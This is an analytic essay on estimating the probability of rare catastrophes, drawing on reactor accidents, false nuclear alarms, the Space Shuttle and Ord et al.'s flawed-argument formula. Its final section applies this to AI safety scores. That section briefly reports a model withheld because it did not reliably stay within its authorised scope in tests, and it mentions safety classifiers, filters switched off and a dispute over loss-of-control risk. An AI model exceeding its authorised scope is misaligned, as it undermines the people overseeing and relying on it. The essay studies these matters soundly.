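Regulators can also combine precursors to estimate the risk for the whole industry. According to Sattison, precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied about 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, while those from 1980 and 1981 implied only 0.16. Near misses had not become rarer, with 58 in those last two years, so counting them alone would not have shown the improvement. Each was less dangerous on average, partly because operators had added protective features after Three Mile Island.

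A few judgements can dominate such an estimate. In the Commission's current list, the significant precursors from 1969 to 1979 have core-damage probabilities that add up to about 1.0. Two events account for 0.7 of that. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry contributes 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco contributes 0.3.

Even these records are incomplete. The 1990 report identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts could not practically assess. The Commission thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because the early screening left out some failures that would qualify today. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the reports, since the selection rules and risk models kept changing.

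### Why counting near misses is not enough

Reactor analysts can estimate the second factor from tests of pumps, valves and steel. Suppose instead that we know only that there were *k* near misses in *T* years and that none became a catastrophe. We take this count at face value, as Thomas argues survivors may do with the frequencies they observe. We use flat priors, which treat all rates of near misses as equally likely, and likewise all chances that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

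With those priors, our average estimate of the rate of near misses is (*k* + 1)/*T*. For the chance that the next one turns into a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/(*k* + 2). Multiplying the two gives the estimated catastrophe rate:

(*k* + 1) / ((*k* + 2)*T*)

With no near misses, the estimate is 1/(2*T*). As the number of near misses, *k*, grows, (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) gets closer to 1, so the estimate approaches 1/*T* but never reaches it. Even a thousand near misses would not quite double the estimate. For an eighty-year record, it ranges from 0.63% a year with no near misses to just under 1.25% with very many.

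This happens because each survived near miss is evidence that near misses are common, but also that they seldom end in catastrophe. The two effects almost cancel out. Using Jeffreys's priors instead of flat ones halves both limits, but the higher limit is still only twice the lower one.

Counting crises doesn't help much with A and B either. The rate they both accept implies about nine crises in eighty years. The chance that none of the nine leads to war is 42% if A is right and 92% if B is right, which favours B by 2.2 to 1. The eighty clean years already favoured B by 2.1 to 1, and counting crises uses essentially the same evidence.

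The number of near misses matters much more if we know something about the second factor from other evidence. Suppose a similar system has had 98 near misses without a catastrophe. Starting from a flat prior, those cases alone would imply a 1% chance that the next near miss becomes a catastrophe. The table shows the estimated yearly chance of catastrophe after eighty years without one if we have this evidence, if we know nothing about the second factor, and if we know that it is exactly 1%.

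| Near misses in eighty years | Second factor unknown | 98 cases from a similar system | Second factor known to be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63% | 0.013% | 0.013% |
| 1 | 0.83% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.63% | 1.3% |

A hundred near misses double the estimate in the first case, but multiply it by about a hundred in the last.

For reactors, the outside knowledge comes from component tests, experience at other plants and the physics of the materials. The method works because core damage usually requires several failures, and engineers can study most of them separately. It is much weaker if the failures share a cause that the analyst has missed, or if nobody can test the last step.

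### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear war has both problems. It could start if a country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate the chance of this happening between the United States and Russia. They list false alarms caused by weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

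The American warning system deals with alarms in stages. When one type of sensor gives a signal, its operators hold a conference. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference. If confidence is high, a third conference follows, at which the president decides whether to launch.

The published figures cover 1977 to 1983, when there were 999 first-stage conferences and six second-stage ones. No American third-stage conference is known. About 0.6% of first-stage alarms therefore reached the second stage, and 999 cases are enough to measure this rate fairly well. Six cases are far too few to measure the chance that a second-stage alarm reaches the president, since they are consistent with any chance up to 39%. The American record contains no evidence about what a president would then decide.

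The Soviet and Russian record adds a little. In 1983, a satellite warning reached roughly the second stage. In 1995, Russia's warning system flagged a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case in which an American or Russian leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning. With a flat prior and one survived case, the chance of a launch in the next such case would be one in three, but that figure comes mostly from the prior.

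Barrett and colleagues used flat priors for the last two steps, from the second stage to the third and from the third to a launch, and combined them with ranges for the other inputs, including the chance of a crisis and the time leaders would have to decide. The preprint's mean estimate is 2% a year and its median is 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

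The model behaves much like the simple formula. When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated chance that each would reach the president went up, which offset part of the reduction in risk. They also assumed that the current warning systems had been in place for 37 years. The simple formula gives between 1.4% and 2.7% a year for that period, and their mean of 2% falls in that range. The agreement could be partly a coincidence, because their model has many more parts, but it suggests that the length of the record and the flat priors strongly influence the mean.

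Two checks in the paper only weakly support the result. Thirty-seven years without such a war rule out rates above 8% a year at the 95% level, but the estimate was already well below that. The median is also close to Hellman's 1%, but Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, and Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from his work.

The model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An error in the chance of a launch would affect both figures, so the comparison could be roughly right even if both figures are wrong. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

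The safeguards could also weaken during a crisis, when alarms are most dangerous. In calm periods, warning officers wanted signals from both satellites and radar. But they also counted intelligence about political tension as a source of warning, and any two of the three sources were enough for high confidence. During a crisis, a single false signal from satellites or radar could therefore be enough. Because political tension can both weaken the safeguards and make alarms more dangerous, how often the system stops false alarms in quiet years doesn't show how well it would work in a crisis.

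### How close did they come?

With so little evidence about the last steps, historians try to judge how close each incident came to war. They often disagree even about what happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes two versions of the event. In one, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and war was avoided only because another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, but the crew was never close to using the torpedo.

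Baum and colleagues list 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They don't score how close each one came, because experts disagree. They also don't estimate the probability of war, because they think an estimate made now would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong.

One disputed case can change an estimate a lot. Suppose a crisis like the Cuban one happens once in eighty years. If Kennedy was right that the chance of war was between one in three and one in two, such crises alone contribute 0.4 to 0.6% a year to the risk. If the real chance was one in a hundred, they contribute about 0.01%. Kennedy knew more than almost anyone about American decisions, but much less about Soviet ones. Stigler (2016) allows in *The Danger of False Peril* that Kennedy's estimate may have been too pessimistic.

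The list of incidents is also incomplete. NORAD, the command that runs the American warning system, has not released figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian systems behave much like American ones. Andrew Bennett, who has studied how to assess nuclear risk, notes that classified data bias the known cases and that the true number of close calls is presumably higher. He thinks a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on the risk. It would give a lower bound on the number of near misses, but we could turn that into a useful bound on the risk of war only if we also knew how dangerous they were.

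### Luck or working safeguards?

People draw opposite conclusions from these incidents. The London think tank Chatham House argues that the world has been lucky, because individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol or political guidance. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

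The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out the most extreme version of the luck explanation. If each of the 49 cases had independently had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only 0.6%. By the rule of three, the average chance was probably below about 6%. But an average of 2% would still have given us only a 37% chance of avoiding war, so we would have been lucky. Even if the average was low, two or three incidents could have been extremely dangerous while the rest were trivial.

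To tell whether safeguards or luck prevented war, we need to know how far each incident got before it was stopped. If the safeguards worked, most false alarms should have stopped at an early check, with several more remaining. If we were lucky, more of them should have reached the last check. Suppose half of serious incidents would reach the last check under the luck explanation, but only 5% would under the safeguards explanation. Archival evidence that one serious incident reached the last check would then favour luck by 10 to 1. Soviet and American records would both matter, since either side could have started the war.

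It also matters whether someone else in the same position would have made the same decision. If an officer ignored an alarm because the rules required a second signal, the safeguard worked, but if the rules told the officer to report an attack, the outcome may have depended on who was on duty. Exercises could show how often other officers would make the same choice, although they may behave differently when they know the alarm isn't real. Even if the officer had reported an attack, the report might have led only to another check, so one person's good judgement doesn't prove that war was otherwise certain.

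Separate tests of the remaining safeguards would help too. At Davis-Besse, tests on the pumps showed that part of the emergency cooling would probably have failed. The incident itself couldn't show this because the lining held. Engineers can test the sensors and communications used for nuclear weapons in a similar way, but nobody can realistically test how a leader would respond when they believe that missiles are on their way.

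### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Smaller disasters provide another way to estimate the second factor. Analysts plot how often disasters of each size occur, fit a curve, and extend it to sizes that nobody has recorded. They often use a power law, in which the rate of events of size *x* or larger is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). The chance that an event of at least size *x* reaches a larger size *X* is then

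(*x*/*X*)^*α*

Suppose we want the chance that a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity kills practically everyone, which is ten times as many people. The formula gives about 32% if *α* is 0.5, 10% if it is 1 and 1% if it is 2. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median for extinction was 30% of their median for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' was 11%. The two groups may not have used a curve, but the difference between them is about as large as if the experts had assumed an *α* of 0.5 and the superforecasters an *α* of 1.

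Asteroids are the best case for this method. Collisions between larger bodies produce fragments of many sizes, which gives a physical reason to expect a regular relationship between size and number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate of one impact in six million years for objects at least 5 km across. Extending that estimate with a power law gives one in 24 million years for objects at least 10 km across if the exponent for diameter is 2, and one in 48 million if it is 3. The difference is modest because the curve extends only from 5 to 10 km, and astronomers can check the curve by counting large objects directly. They still need a separate estimate of how likely such an impact is to kill everyone.

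Wars and pandemics also become rarer as their death tolls rise, but there is no similar physical law to show that the pattern continues. In an invented example, two analysts fit curves to a record of 100 disasters, each of which killed at least 10,000 people. One uses a power law with *α* = 0.5. The other multiplies the same curve by e^(−*x*/100 million), which makes very large disasters much rarer. The table shows how many of the 100 disasters we would expect above a given size under each curve.

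| Deaths | Power law | Curve that bends down |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 32 | 32 |
| More than 1 million | 10 | 9.9 |
| More than 10 million | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| More than 100 million | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| More than 1 billion | 0.32 | 0.00001 |
| More than 8 billion | 0.11 | Practically none |

No realistic record of disasters with up to 10 million deaths could distinguish the two curves. If none of the 100 disasters killed more than 100 million people, the record would favour the second curve by only 1.9 to 1. Yet if the record covered 200 years, the power law would imply a 0.06% yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone, more than half of B's rate, while the second curve would imply practically no chance. We could learn which curve was right only after several disasters larger than any in the record.

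The power law can't be exactly right for the largest death tolls, because it assigns some probability to more deaths than there are people. An analyst could count all of that probability as extinction, or choose a curve that levels off before it reaches the whole population. The data on smaller disasters don't show which choice is better. Death tolls are also often uncertain. The highest estimate for the 1918 influenza is twice the lowest, and such errors matter most for the largest events, which most influence the end of the curve.

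The causes of death can also change with size. A disease may spread more slowly once it has killed many of the people who could pass it on, and isolated groups may escape it, which would make extinction less likely than the curve implies. But somebody could engineer a disease to overcome these limits. A large nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail even in countries far from the fighting. Conventional wars don't have this effect, so a curve fitted to their death tolls could greatly underestimate the danger.

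## How accurate were risk estimates where disasters did occur?

Analysts estimated the chance of a disaster for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and disasters then happened. We can compare the estimates with events to learn how large the errors in such estimates have been and what caused them, but we can't use the comparison to determine whether Assessor A or Assessor B is right about existential catastrophe.

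### Reactor meltdowns

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to reassure the public before it had any good way to estimate the risk. It polled experts and put the chance of the worst kind of accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew, or would ever know, the exact figure.

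The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 replaced guesses of this kind with a calculation. Its analysts used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of equipment failures that could cause it. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says that fault trees were useful for exposing unexpected weaknesses, but that the odds they produced were realistic only if the analysts had enough data and imagination.

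The study's estimate could not have come from the accident record. A summary of the study, reprinted in *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor* by the campaign group CCNR, calls it significant that reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the study's estimate.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the earlier study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that estimate had been right for all these reactors, there would have been only a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The true rate was therefore probably higher,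 but three accidents are too few to show how much higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700.

The comparison also depends on what we count.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All core-melt accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Each melted reactor separately (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
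| The first 4,000 reactor-years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| The years after that | 1 | 11,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 |
| Only accidents from causes analysts already recognised | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The last row is based on how Benjamin and colleagues judged the causes of the accidents. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked the instruments that operators needed to diagnose the problem, and the 1975 study's estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail did not account for this. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. They think only Fukushima came from a known risk, but acknowledge that some would disagree. On this reading, the study was roughly right about the causes it considered, and most of the error came from causes it left out.

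The industry usually points out that the study's figure was for American plants, and that Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design. It adds that operators everywhere have changed their equipment and procedures since these accidents, so the average over fifty years overstates the danger of a reactor today. The fourth row of the table is weak evidence of such an improvement, because even if the rate had never changed, there would have been an 18% chance that at least two of the three accidents fell in the first 4,000 reactor-years. The fall in dangerous precursors after Three Mile Island is better evidence.

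If the reply is correct, it supports a lower estimate for modern reactors, but it doesn't show that the 1975 estimate was accurate. The improvements were partly responses to accidents whose causes the study had missed. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk when the study appeared was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted.

Later analysts could include more of these causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-1150*, a study of five American plants, lists failures that were less well recognised in 1975, such as leaking pump seals and faults that disable several safety systems at once. It also notes that analysts had found new ways for operators to recover from a developing accident, so not every discovery raised the estimate. Even so, it advises caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 by the rule of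 three would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, twenty times the world's total by 2014.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

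Earlier rocket flights provided evidence against the managers' figure. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature design. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

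*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) describes an earlier study for NASA that also found a high failure rate for such boosters, about 1 in 40. NASA set this figure aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment".

The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. Two of those flights ended in disaster, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one flight in 68. The table shows how well several estimates fit the 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster and the complete record, assuming the risk was the same on every flight. The estimate of 1 in 35 comes from a 1983 analysis that relied more heavily on failure data. The estimate in the last row is close to the risk NASA later calculated for the early flights.

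| Chance of loss per flight | Probability of 24 safe flights | Probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 24% |
| 1 in 35 (1983 analysis) | 50% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | less than 1 in 10,000 |

The 24 safe flights favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by less than 1.3 to 1. They ruled out only loss rates above about 12% at the 95% level, so a chance of 1 in 10 was still possible. Someone who initially favoured the managers' estimate at odds of 100 to 1 would have favoured it at 127 to 1 after those flights. The loss of Challenger, which was a thousand times more probable under the engineers' estimate, would then have moved the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate. The complete record favours the engineers' estimate by about 260,000 to 1.

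NASA treated the safe flights as much stronger evidence than this. Challenger was destroyed by the failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster joint. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, but those Shuttles had returned safely, so officials accepted the same risk again. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when it was cut through a whole radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

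### What NASA calculated afterwards

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and thirty years of flight experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a press report of the results that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. By 2011 it had fallen to 1 in 90. A later account of the same work gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.

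If the press figures are right, even the engineers had underestimated the early risk by a factor of about ten, and the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or the reconstructed risk may be somewhat too high. It comes from a model built by analysts who already knew which parts had destroyed two Shuttles.

The reconstruction shows risk falling in steps after major events such as the two accidents, rather than steadily with experience. Hamlin found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of danger. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, as a safety regulator had required, more debris began to strike the Shuttle and the total risk rose by about 80%. A piece of that foam later caused the loss of Columbia.

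Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight, when the accidents had not yet revealed their causes, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its real level. Engineers already knew that the two causes, O-rings failing in the cold and foam damaging the Shuttle, were possible, but NASA greatly underestimated both dangers. Benjamin and colleagues blame inadequate testing and overconfidence from earlier successes.

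### Estimates that held up, and one that was too high

Soon after the Challenger accident, a contractor re-estimated the shuttle's risk for NASA and put the chance of an accident at 1 in 78 per flight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. There was one loss in the 110 flights that followed, compared with the average of 1.4 that this estimate implied.

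This is a success, though the test was not very demanding. The chance of exactly one loss in 110 flights is 35% at a rate of 1 in 78 and 29% at 1 in 234, NASA's own 1998 estimate, so we can't tell from the flights which estimate was better. The flights are strong evidence against NASA's pre-Challenger estimate of 1 in 10,000, under which the chance of one loss would have been about 1%.

Analysts can also overestimate danger. Jones reports an estimate from the Apollo programme that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely, and a NASA calculation that put the programme's chance of success below 5%. Three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad, but Apollo reached the Moon and no Apollo astronaut died in space. NASA's administrator had by then stopped the risk analysis, fearing that the numbers would do "irreparable harm".

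The Apollo figures may have been too pessimistic. Another explanation, from Jones, is that awareness of the danger, especially after the fire, led engineers to design and operate the spacecraft with extraordinary care. If so, the figures may have been reasonable for the programme as it then was, and became wrong because people responded to the danger. The same could happen to a high estimate of existential risk, and the absence of a catastrophe would not show whether the estimate had been mistaken or the response had worked.

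### Cases chosen because disaster struck

People study the reliability of reactors and the Shuttle partly because both had famous accidents. Choosing cases this way makes past estimates look too low, even if they were accurate. Suppose a thousand projects each have a 1% chance of disaster, and their analysts all correctly say so. About ten will end in disaster. A historian who studies only those ten will see a disaster rate of 100% and conclude that the analysts underestimated the risk a hundredfold.

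How much it matters that we picked these cases because disasters occurred depends on how badly the estimate failed. If the 1975 reactor study was right, there was a 4% chance of a record as bad as the real one. If ten industries had each made an equally good estimate, there would have been about a one in three chance that at least one had a record that bad, and textbooks would probably discuss that industry. Selection doesn't excuse the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. Even if that estimate were correct for each of a thousand such programmes, the chance that any would lose two vehicles in 135 flights is about one in a thousand.

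A milder form of this error is to stop counting when a disaster happens. The Shuttle's loss rate was 1 in 25 on the day of the Challenger accident and less than half that by the end of the programme. The rate of two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years may also be too high, because the period was chosen to include both.

The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. Benjamin and colleagues come closer to this with their data on 19 kinds of space rocket that entered service between 1957 and 1999. On average, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. For some of these rockets, they also estimate the ratio of total early risk to the risk from causes already understood. It was about ten for the hurriedly developed Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and about three for the American Atlas. For Delta it was close to one, because its designers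 had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that kept failing. Early risk from overlooked causes is common but not universal, and it seems to be smaller when a design is less new. However, these ratios come from later failures, not from forecasts made in advance.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The 1975 study went wrong mainly through what it left out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to distrust very low estimates. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the chance we want is

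P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

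A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model implying that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is presumably higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake could kill the patient.

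An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric ones. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

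Ord and colleagues then apply the argument to particle colliders. One analysis for the Brookhaven collider put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year, but it took about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. They also say the safety case had a real flaw for five years because it ignored observation selection, though Thomas would say it was right to ignore it.

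*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, in a talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A number that small has no practical meaning on its own, because no human argument is reliable enough to support it. The published case for the collider's safety is stronger than a single number can show, because it adds a third argument to those from evaporation and white dwarfs. Black holes from the collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays are harmless only if black holes quickly shed their electric charge, and current physics suggests that stable black holes couldn't. If these arguments were independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, all three would fail together only one time in a billion. They are not fully independent, because the same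 physicists could have made related mistakes, but together they still leave much less room for error than any one of them.

### Objections to the argument

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, additional uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but they point out that one in a billion is so close to zero that practically any alternative will be higher.

Another worry is that the argument would also count against trivial acts, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own paper could be mistaken. But even if there is a 90% chance that we should use the report's figure of one in a billion, a 10% chance that we should use one in a million makes the overall estimate about one in ten million.

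Ord and colleagues admit that the most difficult quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the total probability of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if that quantity is 10%, but only about two in a billion if it is one in a million. Finding an error in a proof that something is safe returns us to what we believed before we read the proof; it doesn't show that the thing is dangerous. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the starting belief, as does the inference from eighty years without a catastrophe.

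Suppose someone had used the formula before the Challenger accident, giving the managers' reasoning a 90% chance of being sound and accepting the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 if it wasn't. They would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. They could not have learned from the formula which part was going to fail, but they would have seen that the managers' figure was far too low to use.

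### Events with no precedent

A correction factor from these cases can't simply be applied to existential risk, because it depends on the method behind the estimate. The reactor study was too low by a factor of 4 to 10, and multiplying Assessor B's 0.1% a year by ten would give Assessor A's 1%. But the reactor analysts added up the failures they could list, so anything missing from the list made the total too low. B may have no such list, or may already have allowed for unknown causes. The factor also varied from about one for Delta to a thousand or more for the Shuttle's managers, and the Apollo estimates were too high.

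The formula from Ord and colleagues applies to an event with no precedent because it needs no past cases. It changes A's and B's estimates much less than it would change an estimate of one in a billion. Suppose each has a 10% chance of having reasoned badly, in which case the other's figure is right. A's estimate then falls from 1% to 0.91%, while B's rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. Allowing for mistakes therefore narrows the gap between them from a factor of ten to a factor of almost five.

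Engineers could also correct their estimates after a failure, which nobody could do after an extinction. For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of losing a flight typically halved after about 40 launches, because engineers found the cause of each failure and removed it. Assessors of existential risk have to find the causes they have missed without such failures to learn from. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, looking for independent arguments that give the same answer, and setting a "red team" that argues the danger is real against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. If a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, they suggest comparing those predictions with what happened.

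## What does the record so far say about AI safety scores?

AI developers publish ratings of how dangerous their models are. No model has caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers can compare these ratings only with smaller failures, and several serious ones came to light in 2026. Researchers can also test the methods behind a rating, for example by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether an assessment detects it.

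### Five models and no catastrophes

Suppose five models have each been in use for a year without a catastrophe. Scores X and Y both give each model a yearly chance of causing one, but they rank the models in opposite order.

| Model | Score X | Score Y | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.01% | 1% | 0 |
| Birch | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Cedar | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Damson | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0 |
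| Elm | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |

The usual way to check a score is to calculate its correlation with the outcome:

covariance of score and outcome / (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of outcome)

Every outcome here is zero, so the outcomes don't vary and their standard deviation is zero. That makes both the covariance and the denominator zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the correlation is undefined. An undefined correlation is different from a correlation of zero, which would be evidence that the score doesn't track catastrophes. Other tests of a ranking compare the scores of models that caused a catastrophe with the scores of models that did not, so they also need at least one of each.

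Likelihoods can't separate the two scores either. The chance that all five models get through the year is 98.6% under both Score X and Score Y, because both assign the same five numbers to the models in a different order. All 120 possible assignments give the same chance, so the record can't show which model is the most dangerous. If every number were ten times higher, the chance would be 86%, so the record slightly favours lower scores overall, by about 1.1 to 1.

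If some models have been used more than others, the record can spuriously favour one score. If Elm had been in use for two years and the others for one, the clean record would favour Score Y by 1.01 to 1, simply because Score Y assigns the lowest risk to the model with the most use. A single catastrophe caused by Elm would favour Score X by about 100 to 1, but only survivors could use that evidence.

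### The models that people actually use

Another problem with real records is that models change within months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished a pilot risk report in October 2025. The report was based on Claude Opus 4, from that summer, and did not cover two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025). The company's next general report, in February 2026, focused on Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of that report in May. By then, some customers were already using a more capable model, Mythos Preview, to which the report did not apply.

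Three months of using a model without a catastrophe rules out only a chance of catastrophe above 95% per three months, at the usual 95% confidence level. To get a longer record, an assessor has to pool several models and assume that they are alike. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, the pooled record is even weaker evidence about the newest one.

Disputes about new models therefore have to be judged on the arguments. Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. In a November post for Redwood Research, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued that the company's safety reports did not show that the risk of losing control of the models was low. A few weeks of use without a disaster could not settle that disagreement.

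Most of the record also comes from models running with safeguards, such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The clean record may not apply if someone removes these safeguards or steals the model.

There are exceptions, but they are hard to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one. If none of those chats contributed to a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 44 million per chat. But contractors are not a random sample of the people who might want a biological weapon. If none of them wanted one, the chats provide no evidence about the risk from people who do.

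Finally, developers withhold some models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. Anthropic decided not to release a model it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 could be too dangerous to release or simply too specialised.

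If developers withhold the models with the worst safety scores, the released models will have similar scores, and their record will provide little evidence of whether good scores predict safety. Suppose ten of a hundred models have a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have a 0.01% chance. The table shows how likely it is that none of the ninety models developers release causes a catastrophe in a year.

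| Situation | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|
| The score is perfect, so developers withhold all ten dangerous models | 99% |
| The score is useless, so developers withhold ten models at random | 39% |
| The score is useless, but no model was dangerous in the first place | 99% |

If we know that ten of the models are dangerous, a year without catastrophe favours a safety score that works perfectly over a useless one by about 2.6 to 1. If we don't know that, we can't tell from such a year whether the score kept us safe or there were no dangerous models to find.

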